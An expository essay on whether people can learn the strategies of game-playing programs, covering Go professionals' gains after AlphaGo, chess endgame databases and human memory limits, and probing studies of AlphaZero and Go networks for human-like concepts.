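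The measure may miss some progress. If both players now make fewer mistakes in the opening, they should reach the middle game with more equal chances. A one-point mistake then lowers a player's chance of winning more than it would in a one-sided game. Professionals could therefore be losing fewer points than before and still get the same grades. Measuring how many points each move loses would avoid this problem.

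Middle-game positions may also have become harder. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* measures how much the unsettled parts of a board depend on one another. The researchers used KataGo to estimate who was likely to end up owning each point, added a stone at random, and recorded which groups and disputed areas changed together. A high score means one move can affect several fights at once. They scored the first 200 moves of professional games from 1980 to 2026. Scores were fairly steady until 2007, began to rise around 2008, peaked between 2016 and 2019, and have stayed high since.

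This measures style, not quality. Among amateurs, the weakest players have the highest scores because they start many local fights and leave them unsettled, so the rise among professionals isn't just a sign of greater skill. The rise began in 2008, eight years before AlphaGo's match with Lee, so AlphaGo can't have started it. The best programs of 2008 were too weak to teach professionals much, so the change probably began with human players. The later surge fits the spread of stronger programs. A habit of leaving several connected fights open, unlike a memorised corner sequence, has to work in positions that nobody prepared.

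If professionals now choose more difficult middle games and their moves are no worse than before, they may have improved after all, but they have not learned to handle such positions as programs do. The same researchers found that human errors become steadily more common through the late middle game as fights accumulate, while the errors of the programs they tested stay rare. They attribute the remaining difference in style partly to working memory, and suggest that people settle weak groups early to keep the position manageable. Working memory would then limit how well people can use the programs' strategies without a computer, but the researchers inferred this from the games and did not test anyone's memory.

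The studies' data also end early. Shin and colleagues' Korean records end in March 2020, less than two and a half years after Leela Zero's release. Choi and colleagues' move grades end in 2019, and the grades that run to 2021 cover only the first 60 moves. If middle-game ideas take five or ten years to learn, the studies would have missed most of that learning.

### Who learned most

Choi and colleagues found that professionals at every level improved. The average error in opening moves fell by up to 44.8% among the top tenth of players and by up to 49.3% among the weakest professionals. The gains therefore did not require a champion's talent. This doesn't show that the programs' ideas were easy to understand, because players can follow good opening advice without understanding it.

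The results for corner patterns seem to support the opposite conclusion. In 2021 the ten most common patterns made up 66.8% of those played by the top tenth of professionals and 52.6% of those played by the bottom tenth. Choi and colleagues suggest that the best players adopted the new patterns more readily because they could work out why the moves were good and how to continue afterwards. That is possible, but top players may just study the fashionable patterns harder, since they have more prize money at stake and face better-prepared opponents.

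The two findings are compatible because adopting a pattern is not the same as playing better. A weaker player may improve a great deal by dropping a few bad habits, without learning the most fashionable sequences, while a stronger player may replace one good sequence with another that the program rates only slightly higher.

For the same reason, none of these averages can show that players acquired a particular strategic concept. The early gain of about 11 percentage points per player could come from a new way of judging positions, or from dropping three bad exchanges that each lost just under four points. Players who leave out the final exchanges of the 3-3 invasion because the program does so get the same grade as players who see how those exchanges strengthen the wall. The two groups would play differently only in a position where the usual advice is wrong.

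## Chess endgame databases and the limits of memory

Records of professional Go don't show whether the limits of working memory keep people from playing as programs do. Chess endgames are better for studying this question because computers can work out perfect play in every position with only a few pieces left, so moves can be checked without relying on a program's estimate. Experts have tried to learn such endgames since the 1970s, sometimes with unrestricted access to all the answers. The endgames they failed to master are the best support for the idea that people cannot use some strategies without a computer's help.

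### How a database plays

An *endgame database*, or *tablebase*, lists every position with a particular small set of pieces. A computer builds it backwards, starting with every position in which White has given checkmate. It then finds those in which White can give checkmate on the next move, then those in which Black cannot prevent this, and continues until no new positions turn up. The finished table gives how many moves each position is from the end, so White can always choose the quickest win and Black can hold out as long as possible.

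In the 1970s Ken Thompson, a computer scientist at Bell Laboratories, made a table of the roughly four million positions with king and queen against king and rook. Players knew the queen should win and thought it fairly easy. Donald Michie, a British pioneer of artificial intelligence, recalls in *Human Window on the World* (1985) that Thompson presented the program at a conference in Toronto in 1977. Two strong masters, Hans Berliner and Lawrence Day, took the queen against it and could not win, despite many attempts. ChessBase's *How God plays chess* reports the same result for top players at a tournament in New Jersey. Berliner and Day wanted to know the ideas behind the defence, but Thompson could not tell them, because the table held only positions and moves.

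These failures came on first acquaintance with the ending, so they are weaker evidence of a limit than they seem. The American grandmaster Walter Browne also failed to beat Thompson's table at his first attempt, but after studying the ending he tried again and won, even though it has four million positions.

### Chunks and working memory

*Working memory* holds whatever a person is thinking about at a given moment. In 1956 the psychologist George Miller suggested that people can keep about seven items in mind for a short time. *The magical number 4 in short-term memory* (2001) reviews many later experiments and puts the limit at three to five.

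Chess players work within the limits of memory by remembering a whole pattern, which psychologists call a *chunk*, as a single item. A beginner has to remember a king and the three pawns in front of it as four items, while a master remembers them as one, a castled king. After looking at a position from a real game for five seconds, a master can put most of the pieces back from memory, while a beginner can put back only a few. The master loses most of this advantage if the pieces are placed at random. Masters therefore owe their good memory for positions to the patterns they have learned. Some psychologists think masters also use *templates*, which are larger patterns with gaps for the details of a particular game.

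Recognising a chunk can bring a plan to mind, so after enough practice a player simply sees a good move that once took reasoning to find. Chunks can also contain smaller chunks, so a limit of four items does not restrict how complicated a strategy can be. Someone who favours the exposure explanation can say that a machine's strategy seems unmanageable only because people have not yet had time to turn it into chunks.

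But chunking works only if a strategy has parts that mean much the same thing wherever they occur. If the right move depends on the exact square of every piece, learning one position teaches a player nothing about the next. Michie and Hayes-Michie's *Semi-Automatic Methods of Knowledge Enhancement* (1988) includes a chess master's example from the ending of queen against two bishops. White has a king on h5 and a queen on e8, and Black has a king on g7 and bishops on f6 and f5. If it is White's turn, White can do no better than draw. If all five pieces start one column to the left, White wins, although their positions relative to one another are the same.

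A player can memorise a few dozen such exceptions. The argument that people could not use some strategies unaided rests on the possibility that in some games the exceptions outnumber the rules. A strategy for such a game would have no parts that are both small enough to remember and reliable enough to be worth learning, and practice would not create any.

### The human window

Michie asked which ways of playing an ending a person could both understand and carry out. He called this range of methods the *human window*. Van Emden and Vellino's *From Chinese Room to Human Window* explains the idea by comparing how much memory and calculation each method needs.

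King and pawn against king is one of the simplest chess endings, and a table of 98,304 entries is enough to play it perfectly. If mirror images count as the same position, the pawn has 24 possible squares and each king has 64, which gives 24 × 64 × 64 = 98,304 entries. A player only has to look up the position and make the move listed beside it. Printed with 100 entries to a page, the table would fill 983 pages, and Thompson's table for queen against rook would fill 40,000. People could easily follow either table, but they would not learn why any of the moves is good, and nobody could memorize all the entries.

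The opposite extreme is a short program that contains only the rules of chess and tries every continuation to the end. It needs hardly any memory, and anyone who plays chess can understand how it works. Nobody could do its calculations, though. If each player had ten possible moves at every turn, the next 20 turns could go in 10<sup>20</sup> ways.

Van Emden and Vellino describe two kinds of compromise. One is to replace groups of table entries with a rule. Chess textbooks do this for a pawn running towards the far edge of the board with only the enemy king to stop it. The player imagines a square with one side stretching from the pawn to that edge. If the enemy king can step inside the square, it will catch the pawn. A player can learn this rule in a minute, and it replaces a great many entries.

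The other compromise is to divide the ending into stages, each with a goal that brings the win closer. Four stages of five turns each would have 4 × 10<sup>5</sup> = 400,000 continuations, compared with 10<sup>20</sup> for a search through all 20 turns. That is still too many for a person to check, but a player with a clear goal can ignore most of them. This works only if each goal is something a player can recognise on the board and reach within a few moves, and if the win is easier from there.

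According to van Emden and Vellino, compromises like these also make the most efficient use of a computer's resources. A program that stores more positions calculates less, but each further saving in calculation takes more memory, and vice versa. They infer that something like human concepts would be useful to a machine with limited resources. This is encouraging for Go, where no machine could store every position. But a summary compact enough for a machine may still be far too large for a person. AlphaGo Zero's weights are a tiny summary of Go, yet no player could memorise them.

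Michie allowed that some tasks may have no human window. As an ending gets longer, the player needs more rules or more calculation, and reducing one increases the other. Beyond some length, every workable method may require more of one or the other than a person can manage. Van Emden and Vellino argue that queen against rook has not reached that point, and Browne's win supports their argument.

### A win in 262 moves

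The most famous ending that may lack a human window is king, rook and knight against king and two knights. Players had assumed it was usually a draw. In 1991 the computer scientist Lewis Stiller found that the side with the rook wins from 78% of positions, although it may need 243 moves just to reach a simpler ending. In 2000 Thompson and Peter Karrer found the longest forced checkmate, which takes 262 moves if both sides play perfectly.

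People often say that a grandmaster understands these moves no better than a beginner does. In most endings a player can see progress, for example when the defending king has to retreat to the edge of the board. Here the kings and knights move around for hundreds of moves with no visible progress for White. Larger databases contain even longer wins. Five positions taken 100 moves apart from a 549-move win can all look equally far from the end, even to an experienced player. If the win had stages that people could recognise, they should at least be able to put the five positions in order.

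However, the comparison between grandmasters and beginners comes from people's impressions as they play through the moves, not from an experiment, so it is little evidence of what a grandmaster could learn in five years. Grandmasters have had access to the moves but almost no reason to study them, and few would spend the time. Under the usual rules, either player can claim a draw after 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, so the 262-move win is useless in a tournament.

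The database also gives the shortest win, which need not be the easiest to understand. Any scrambled Rubik's cube has a solution of 20 moves or fewer, but the shortest solutions have little structure that a person can follow. The fastest human solvers take around 50 moves, working through intermediate goals with a few dozen to a few hundred memorised sequences. White might also have a longer way to win the chess ending, with stages that people would recognise, but nobody can tell from the 262 moves whether it exists. Go players are in a similar position when they study a program's moves, since they could become just as strong by a different method.

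The table itself contains no strategic concepts. It treats every position separately, and nothing in one entry carries over to another. So if no person could ever master this ending, that would show that perfect play in a small game can be too irregular to summarise, not that a machine had an idea people could not grasp. A Go network has to summarise because it must choose moves in positions that were not in its training, so some of what it has learned must carry over from one position to another.

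### Roycroft's experiment

John Roycroft, a British specialist in chess endings, gave the question a fairer test when he set out to learn a very long win by practising against a perfect opponent. Roycroft edited *EG*, a magazine about endings, and was a strong player but not a master. He described the experiment in a paper, "Expert Against Oracle", which Michie and Hayes-Michie attached to their report.

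He chose king and two bishops against king and knight, which has about 250 million positions. Players had long considered the ending a draw, partly because of a defence that Josef Kling and Bernhard Horwitz published in 1851. Thompson computed the database at Roycroft's suggestion, and it showed that White wins from nearly every position. White may need up to 66 moves to capture the knight, after which checkmate is easy.

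Kling and Horwitz had put the knight diagonally next to a corner square, with the king beside it. Chess players call a defence that cannot be broken a *fortress*. The bishops can break this one, so it is a *pseudo-fortress*. The idea makes the ending much easier to follow, because Black is trying to reach this defence and White is trying to prevent it. Even after White drives the king out, Black may be able to set up the same defence in another corner. Roycroft knew of only four positions in which White forces the king out and Black can never rebuild, and these gave White something specific to aim for.

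In 1983 he divided a win of maximum length into five stages:

| What happens | Approximate number of moves |
|---|---|
| White frees a trapped king or bishop | up to 12 |
| Black retreats from the centre and sets up the pseudo-fortress | 14 |
| White breaks it so that Black cannot rebuild it | 8 |
| Black fights for freedom and often seems close to success | more than 20 |
| White wins the knight | 12 |

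Roycroft's account of the fourth stage, which takes up almost a third of the win, differs from his accounts of the others. He called the stage complex and fluid, and remarked on its "excruciating slowness and mystery". He could name it and say how it began and ended, but he gave White no goal or plan for the moves in between.

The experiment began in October 1984. Roycroft first studied the ending without the database, apart from 12 lines of its play that were already in print. He then took the side with the bishops in ten test positions and played against the database's perfect defence. He won eight of them with a move efficiency of 38%, where perfect play scores 100%.

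He then had unlimited use of the database, which gave him all the best moves in any position and the number of moves left before the win, but no reasons. His situation was much like that of the Go professionals who later studied with Leela Zero, except that the database's answers were certain to be right. In a second test he won seven positions out of ten, and a transmission error spoiled one game. His efficiency rose to 51.4%.

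He did not win more games than before. Even if he had won the spoiled game, he would only have matched his earlier eight. The difference is too small to show a decline, because a player with a 75% chance of winning each game would typically vary by one or two wins between sets of ten. His efficiency rose by about a third, which suggests that he had learned to find quicker routes to a win. But he still played far from perfectly, even after consulting a source that could always show him which move to make.

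Michie and Hayes-Michie conclude that Roycroft could not master the whole ending but achieved "at least partial mastery". Others have since described the attempt as a limited success. This is fair if the aim was perfect play, or if the question is how much the database taught him. But it understates what he did before he could use the database freely. He won eight positions out of ten against a perfect defence, in an ending that experts had misjudged for more than a century. Those wins count against the claim that people cannot use the strategy unaided.

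Roycroft had done better with king and rook against king and knight. When Danny Kopec and Tim Niblett tested him on that ending in 1980, again with a database to check his moves, he played perfectly. Nobody had fully understood that ending either before a computer solved it, but it has one piece fewer, and an extra piece multiplies the number of positions by about 60. Since Roycroft took both tests, a difference in talent cannot explain why he mastered only the smaller ending.

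Roycroft's results are what one would expect if understanding fades gradually as problems become more complicated, as Boudry and colleagues predicted, but also if the larger ending simply takes longer to learn. The experiment tested one person on two endings, and nobody tested him again after another ten years of practice. His results fit a limit on working memory, but they are not direct evidence of one because the experiment did not measure how much he had to keep in mind.

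### Thirteen masters and a queen

Michie and Hayes-Michie wanted to study what they called *ultra-complex domains*, problems so complicated that experts have no effective concepts for them and cannot construct any. Since Roycroft had partly mastered two bishops against knight, they moved on to queen against two bishops, which they considered harder. Roycroft sent 13 chess masters and endgame experts a single win of 71 moves and asked them to describe its main features, including his own five stages of the earlier ending as a guide.

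Only three replied, and all three wanted to remain anonymous. Michie and Hayes-Michie thought the problem's complexity had apparently overawed the other ten. That may be so, but people ignore letters for many reasons, so the missing replies don't show that those ten failed to understand the problem.

Those who replied disagreed about whether the win had stages. One master divided it into three: White frees the king in ten moves, squeezes the Black pieces from both sides for 33, and spends the last 28 driving them towards a corner, with the queen working like a sheepdog. Another saw no stages, only recurring features, such as sudden long queen moves to control important squares from far away.

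The longest reply, by the master who gave the example of the shifted pieces, describes stages in the win but questions whether they exist: in translating the win for humans, "we 'invent' phases and short manoeuvres, but are they really there?" The master recognised all the short manoeuvres and thought none of them new, but saw no pattern from which a player could tell which one to use next. The master was inclined to see the whole win as one long manoeuvre, and thought that the best players could hardly foresee a tenth of it.

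This is close to the argument from working memory. The parts were small and familiar enough to remember, but knowing them did not tell a player how to combine them. Go players who understand territory, influence and heavy groups might be stuck in the same way if a program combined these ideas by a rule too intricate to follow. Yet the same master was fairly hopeful about practice, and expected teachers to devise patterns, real or imaginary, until players could win. It would matter little if players took more moves than the computer, and invented patterns can work as stages towards a win even if they do not occur in the perfect one.

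The masters had only one example, which is very little to learn a concept from. Someone who saw one game of Go would probably not discover what makes a group heavy. One of the three masters had some further information from the computer and still said that more examples would have helped.

### Getting rules out of the tables

Experts may be unable to find concepts in a table of a hundred million positions, even if some are there. Michie and Hayes-Michie hoped that a program could find them and then teach them to people. They expected that people could grasp these concepts but not discover them unaided.

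Programs of the time could already derive rules from raw examples and apply them, but people often found the rules too confusing to be of much use. Alen Shapiro reviews this problem in a doctoral thesis on chess endings. Shapiro instead used examples from an expert and built up the solution from smaller problems. The resulting rules classified endgame positions correctly, and people could understand them. But a human had already done part of the work of finding concepts by deciding how to divide up the problem.

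Michie observes in *Experiments on the Mechanization of Game-learning* (1982) that chess masters easily recognise certain patterns in the rook against knight endgame that are hard to program. People can evidently use a concept without being able to define it, so they might be able to learn a machine's idea from examples even if nobody could put it into words.

Stephen Muggleton wrote a program called CIGOL that could propose new concepts. Michie and Hayes-Michie describe a session in which a user teaches it about illegal positions with a king and rook against a king. The user first enters a position with the White king on c4, the rook on h1 and the Black king on d5, which is illegal because kings may not stand next to each other. The user then enters another illegal position, with the kings on c5 and d6 and the rook again on h1.

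CIGOL looks for a shorter way to describe both examples. It first asks whether a position is always illegal when the kings are in those two columns and the rook is on h1. The user says no. CIGOL then proposes an unnamed relation that holds between 4 and 5 and between 5 and 6, and asks what to call it. The user types "adjacent". The program has found a useful idea that it wasn't given, using two examples and one correction.

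The session ends with a concept that a person understands, but the procedure guarantees this because CIGOL discards any idea that the user rejects as meaningless. It would discard even the best idea in a database if no user could recognise it. The test case was also very easy, because there are only 64 × 64 × 64 = 262,144 ways to place the three pieces and every chess player already knows when kings are adjacent. By the end of 1988 the project had not extracted a new concept from any of the large databases.

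Human experts made more progress by hand. John Nunn, an English grandmaster and one of the 13 people Roycroft wrote to, examined large numbers of database positions and turned what he found into advice and examples for players. He published books on rook endings (1992), endings without pawns (1994) and endings with bishops and knights (1995). They show that a patient expert can get a good deal of usable knowledge out of tables that contain no explanations. They do not show how much of it a reader can apply at the board, or how much of perfect play the advice leaves out.

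The Slovenian computer scientist Ivan Bratko, who had worked with Michie on the two bishops against the knight, later returned to the problem with colleagues in Ljubljana. They chose king, bishop and knight against king, a difficult ending that many club players cannot win. A chess expert explained why particular positions were good or bad, and a learning program used these explanations to form rules that agreed with the database. The result was a list of goals for White in order of priority, with a short search to find moves that achieve them.

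Van Emden and Vellino describe this compromise, in which a player has few enough goals to remember and little enough calculation to do at the board. The player doesn't have to find the shortest win, so the rules can leave out many of the exceptions that perfect play would need. But people could win with a bishop and knight long before they had databases, so Bratko's group knew that a human method existed. With a rook and knight against two knights, White may need about eight times as many moves, and nobody knows whether such a list of goals exists.

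## What game-playing networks encode

A neural network, unlike an endgame database, has to group positions by features they share. To find out whether those features resemble human concepts, researchers examine the network's *activations*, the numbers it calculates between taking in the board and choosing a move.

### How a linear probe works

The main tool is the *linear probe*, a simple classifier used to detect a human concept from the network's activations. Researchers label positions by whether they show the concept, such as a Go group in *atari*, which the opponent can capture on the next move. They run the trained network on every position and record the activations in one layer. Then they fit the probe, which multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results, and predicts that the concept is present if the total is high enough. They test it on new positions.

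Suppose that a layer produces only two numbers for each position:

| Position | First activation | Second activation | Group in atari? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | yes |
| B | 6 | 4 | yes |
| C | 4 | 6 | no |
| D | 1 | 3 | no |

The first number minus the second is 2 in A and B and −2 in C and D, though neither number is enough on its own. The probe can therefore use weights of 1 and −1 and predict an atari whenever the weighted sum is above zero. If a new position produces 5 and 2, the sum is 3, so the probe predicts an atari, and the researchers can check the board to see whether there is one.

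Real layers have thousands of activations, so a probe might succeed regardless of what the network has learned. As a check, researchers fit the same kind of probe to the raw board, to an untrained network or to meaningless labels. *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (Lovering, Forde and colleagues, 2022) studied an AlphaZero-style program for Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. It compared real boards with boards whose cells had been shuffled consistently. The shuffled boards contain the same information, but their patterns mean nothing in Hex. If a probe does much better on the real boards, that is evidence that the network has learned something about the game.

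### Human chess concepts in AlphaZero

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues carried out the first large study of this kind in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021). AlphaZero had never seen a human game. They examined 20 of its layers, each with 16,384 activations. They took many of their concepts, including king safety and *mobility* (how freely the pieces can move), from Stockfish 8, a chess program whose developers wrote its evaluation rules by hand. They added 116 concepts of their own, such as pins and forks, and fitted each probe to up to 100,000 positions from human games.

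The probes predicted many concepts, including whether the opponent was threatening checkmate, more accurately from the network than from the raw board. From the middle of the network, they also predicted Stockfish's overall score for a position, achieving above 0.75 on a scale where 0 is no better than always guessing the average and 1 is perfect.

Material, the total value of each side's pieces, began to affect AlphaZero's evaluations after about 16,000 of its million training steps. King safety, threats and mobility followed from about 32,000. Before seeing the probe results, Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion who worked on the study, compared games between versions of the program from different points in training. He noticed that the program had a solid grasp of material at 32,000 steps but not at 16,000, and that its main improvement by 64,000 was in king safety. An expert could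 therefore see in the program's play much the same progress that the probes found in its activations.

This overlap is hard to reconcile with Fazi's claim that there is no common standard for comparing human and machine abstractions. But it doesn't show that human concepts cover everything in the network. Each probe reads one combination of activations, and the network's 16,384 activations can be combined in many other ways that nobody has labelled.

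Probes for pawn concepts often scored badly, and a few scored close to zero. McGrath and colleagues suspect that their method was partly responsible, because it penalised probes for using many activations. A concept that the network spreads over the whole board would then score badly even if all the information was there, and there are usually more pawns on the board than any other kind of piece.

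The researchers looked for features without choosing labels first, using an algorithm that compresses the activations in each layer into 36 recurring patterns, or 720 for the whole network. Some had a clear meaning, such as one in the third layer that showed how many enemy pieces could move to each square. Most of the patterns in later layers remain unexplained. They may include concepts that no human has. They may also be hard to interpret because 36 is the wrong number of patterns per layer, or because some make sense only to someone who already understands the earlier layers.

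### Human terms in Go networks

Many Go concepts are hard to define by a formula, so Tomlin, He and Klein (2022), in *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations*, took their labels from 458,182 comments that volunteer reviewers wrote on 9,524 games. They used a probe to predict from a network's activations whether the comment on a position contained a particular term. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

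| Term | Network that imitates human moves | Network that learned from self-play |
|---|---|---|
| Pincer (an attack on a stone approaching a corner) | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Joseki | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Ko (a repeating capture) | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Atari | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| Cut (a move that separates two groups) | 0.64 | 0.65 |

The second network had learned without human games, yet the probes read almost every human term from it at least as well as from the first. The same terms were easy to read from both networks. These terms therefore seem to describe features of the game that are useful to a learner whether or not it learns from human games.

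The low scores for atari and cuts come largely from the labels. Reviewers often don't mention an atari because both players can see it. Tomlin and colleagues also used simple rules to label cuts, ladders and a few other patterns directly from the board. With these labels, the average score was above 0.95 for both networks, compared with about 0.7 for the terms in the comments.

### Do later layers become alien?

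In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) reported the less encouraging result that human concepts became harder to detect in the later layers of a chess-playing transformer. The network has 270 million weights and plays at grandmaster level without search. Experts had labelled positions with six concepts, including control of the centre and knight outposts (advanced squares where a knight is hard to dislodge). The best probes classified up to 85% of positions correctly in the early layers, but only 50–65% by layer 15 of 18, compared with 50% for guessing.

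The researchers also tested the probes on 240 positions from Chess960, a form of chess that shuffles the pieces' starting positions so that memorised openings are useless. Accuracy fell again, by 10–20% according to the paper's summary, but the detailed results show drops of about 1.5 to 12 percentage points, averaging about 8. Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the network relies on memorised patterns, and that its representations become more alien the deeper one looks.

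The decline across layers has less dramatic explanations. Early layers are close to the input, and a probe might read something like the advance of a pawn almost directly from the board. The researchers report no comparison with the raw board or an untrained network that would rule this out. Later layers have to evaluate a move, so they can discard information that earlier layers have already used, just as a human player can forget the details of an exchange after working out that it wins a pawn. McGrath and colleagues saw this loss of information in AlphaZero, where probes for threats and for differences in material did best in early layers and much worse in later ones.

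Later layers may also contain calculations about the current position, which are not concepts. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* reports that simple probes on another chess network predicted the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy. Human concepts also don't always become harder to detect in later layers. In both Go networks that Tomlin and colleagues studied, the terms from the comments were easiest to detect in the later layers. In Hex, Lovering and colleagues found that patterns that win at once were easiest to detect in the final layers, while patterns that help only later were easiest to detect in the middle layers.

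The chess transformer also provides a clear example of a probe missing information that was present. The transformer splits each position into 79 pieces of text, and the simpler probes used the activations for only one of them. The researchers also fitted a small neural network to the activations for all 79. This network could have matched the simple linear classifier by using only the activations the classifier used, but it scored 12 to 17 points lower than the classifier on standard chess. Training must have failed to find the right weights, perhaps because there were too few examples.

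The drop on Chess960 may reflect a real weakness, since the transformer also plays that game much worse, at closer to amateur level. The drop is therefore a poor guide to superhuman programs. A network that fails to apply a human concept in unfamiliar positions has a gap in its own knowledge, much as KataGo did with the ring of stones. The failure isn't evidence that the network has an idea people lack.

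### When the label is wrong

A probe may miss something that a network represents, even something people find easy, because the researchers chose the wrong labels. *How GPT learns layer by layer* (2025) describes an example from the board game Othello. Researchers had trained a network to predict legal moves from lists of earlier moves, and at first they could recover the board from its activations only with more complicated, nonlinear probes. Neel Nanda, another researcher, later succeeded with a linear probe by labelling pieces as "mine" or "theirs" instead of black or white.

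Suppose an activation in an Othello-playing network is +1 when the piece on a certain square belongs to the player whose turn it is, and −1 when it belongs to the opponent. On Black's turn, +1 means a black piece, but on White's turn it means a white one. A linear probe for "black" fails because it has to give the activation the same weight on every turn. Othello players also distinguish their own pieces from their opponent's, so the probe fails even though the activation encodes a concept people understand.

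Something similar may happen in Go with *liberties*, the empty points next to a group. An expert player who commented on *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* expects networks to track *fighting liberties*, roughly the number of moves an opponent would realistically need to capture the group. A group with two liberties may take three moves to capture if the opponent first has to connect some stones. A probe for the literal count might do badly, although strong players routinely think in terms of fighting liberties.

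A probe can also decode a concept that people cannot use. McGrath and colleagues count Stockfish's overall score as a human concept because people wrote the formula. But the formula adds up many separate terms, and no one could calculate it exactly in their head during a game. The probes still decode it from AlphaZero fairly well. Whether a linear probe can decode a concept is therefore a poor guide to whether a person can learn it, and an even poorer guide to whether they could use it unaided.

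### Information that a network contains but does not use

Even when a probe finds a concept, the network may not use it to choose moves. Lovering and colleagues therefore tested a Hex program on positions it could win only by making the moves a particular concept called for. By the end of training, it could win the positions for every concept that helps a player connect pieces. *Recognizing Atari and Assessing Sente* (Chen, Deng and Paullada, 2026) reports that the program also encoded which cells could no longer affect the result, but still played in them.

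A more direct test is to alter part of the network and see whether its choice changes. *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* used such methods on Leela Zero and found that a very small part of the network was responsible for how it evaluates ladders, which are zigzag chases. In this case the program uses something close to a human concept, and people can locate where in the network it does so.

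Chen and colleagues show why high average accuracy can mislead. They used 1,000 pairs of positions that differed by a single stone to test a language model trained to play and discuss Go. In each pair, a certain move gave atari in the first position but not in the second. The model judged both positions correctly in only 14.6% of pairs, and in 58.1% it predicted atari for both. It seemed to react to groups with few liberties, which often accompany atari. A probe can make the same mistake, so pairs like these would be a good test of whether it has found the concept or something that usually accompanies it.

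### Patterns that puzzled professionals

Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining How a Neural Network Play the Go Game*, looked for patterns in KataGo's value network without starting from human terms. They removed stones from a position and recorded how the network's evaluation changed. For two stones, the effect of having them together is

evaluation with both − evaluation with the first only − evaluation with the second only + evaluation with neither.

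If these evaluations are 1.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0, the two stones add 0.6 more together than separately. The calculation extends to larger sets. The researchers studied ten stones at a time, which gives 2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024 combinations to evaluate.

About 100 to 250 patterns were usually enough to account for the evaluation of one position. The method first found many patterns that involved a large number of stones. Zhou and colleagues think such patterns are usually specific to one position, and they adjusted the method to produce simpler ones. If the complicated patterns don't apply to other positions, they are not strategic concepts, even if they matter to a particular evaluation.

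Professional players then examined some of the combinations and could explain several of them. In one position, a white stone added little because neighbouring stones already served the same purpose, which any strong player would call a wasted move. The professionals could not explain other combinations. In the same position, a set of three stones counted in White's favour, but exchanging one for a different stone made the set count in Black's favour.

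These puzzling patterns may be machine-only concepts, but the evidence is weak. Removing stones creates boards that almost never occur in a game, so the network's evaluations of them may be unreliable. Like the chess masters who received a single 71-move win from Roycroft, the professionals were also trying to explain isolated examples. Nobody gave them a series of positions with the same pattern or tested whether they could learn to recognise it.

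### New words for machine concepts

If a network has a useful concept that people lack, people won't have a word for it. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, propose inventing one. They suggest that AlphaGo may have had a general concept behind move 37 that people still don't understand. But AlphaGo switched to the move late, so it may not have had one. Hewitt and colleagues would also give separate names to machine concepts that look familiar. If a network's version of "heavy" had its own name, researchers would be less likely to assume that it matched the human one.

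Hewitt and colleagues argue that new words are useful even if people can describe anything with the words they already have, because long descriptions are awkward to use. Anyone who had to manage without the word "house" would find this. In Go, a short name could also help a player remember a complicated pattern as a single chunk. But Hewitt and colleagues accept that a name doesn't supply understanding, and say that a new word will succeed only if a learner can grasp the concept with some help.

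Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues tried the idea on language models in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025). They added a new word to a small Google model and adjusted only the numbers that represent the word, until requests containing it produced one-sentence answers. When they asked the model for synonyms, its suggestions included "lack". Asking for "a lack answer" then cut the model's average response from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request cut a different Google model's median response from 37 sentences to 4.

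Researchers call "lack" a *machine-only synonym* for "brief" because no English speaker would guess that it has that meaning. Yet everyone understands the concept of brevity. A set of uninterpretable activations in a Go network might likewise represent an idea that a player could learn quickly, or one that no player could ever use. KataGo can't suggest synonyms, so a new word for one of its features would have to be defined by example positions, like those that researchers drew from AlphaZero's activations to teach chess grandmasters.

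## Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to chess grandmasters

The most direct way to test whether people can learn a concept that only a program uses is to teach them one. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried this with four of the world's best chess players. They searched AlphaZero's network for ideas that seemed to be missing from human games, picked positions that illustrated each idea, and tested whether the players could then solve new positions of the same kind. All four players improved, but the experiment was small and had no control group, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the concepts.

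### Finding the idea behind a plan

McGrath and colleagues had started from human concepts and used linear probes to look for them in AlphaZero's activations. Schut and colleagues wanted concepts that nobody had named, so they started from AlphaZero's choices. In any position, its tree search selects one line of play and rejects many others. If the selected line serves some purpose, the activations for positions along it should differ from the activations for positions along a rejected line.

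The researchers took positions from AlphaZero's games in which two versions of the program, 75 Elo points apart, favoured different moves. The stronger version would score about 61% against the weaker, so their disagreements probably involve something AlphaZero learned late in training. The researchers ignored pairs of lines the program rated almost equally, since its choice between them might be arbitrary.

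For each remaining case they looked for a list of weights, *v*, with one weight for each activation in a layer. As in a linear probe, the weighted sum of the activations gives a score for how strongly a position shows the concept. The score has to be at least as high after each move of the preferred line as after the same number of moves of the rejected line. Many lists of weights meet this condition, so the method picks the one with the smallest total size:

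minimise |*v*<sub>1</sub>| + |*v*<sub>2</sub>| + … + |*v*<sub>d</sub>|

such that *v* · *z*<sub>t</sub><sup>+</sup> ≥ *v* · *z*<sub>t</sub><sup>−</sup> for every *t* up to *T*.

Here *d* is the number of activations in the layer, *z*<sub>t</sub><sup>+</sup> and *z*<sub>t</sub><sup>−</sup> are the activations after *t* moves of the preferred and rejected lines, respectively, and *T* is the length of the lines. Setting every weight to zero satisfies these conditions as written, so a usable version must require a positive gap between the two scores.

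Suppose that the gap must be at least 1 and that a layer has only three activations:

| Moves played | Preferred line | Rejected line | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4, 2, 1 | 3, 3, 1 | 1, −1, 0 |
| 2 | 5, 2, 3 | 4, 2, 4 | 1, 0, −1 |
| 3 | 6, 4, 3 | 5, 3, 2 | 1, 1, 1 |

The weights 1, 0 and 0 give a gap of exactly 1 after every move, and their total size is 1. The weights 1.5, 0.5 and 0 also work, with gaps of 1, 1.5 and 2, but their total size is 2. The method prefers the smaller total, so it keeps only the first activation. In a real layer, this preference sets most of the weights to zero, which is meant to remove activations unrelated to the plan.

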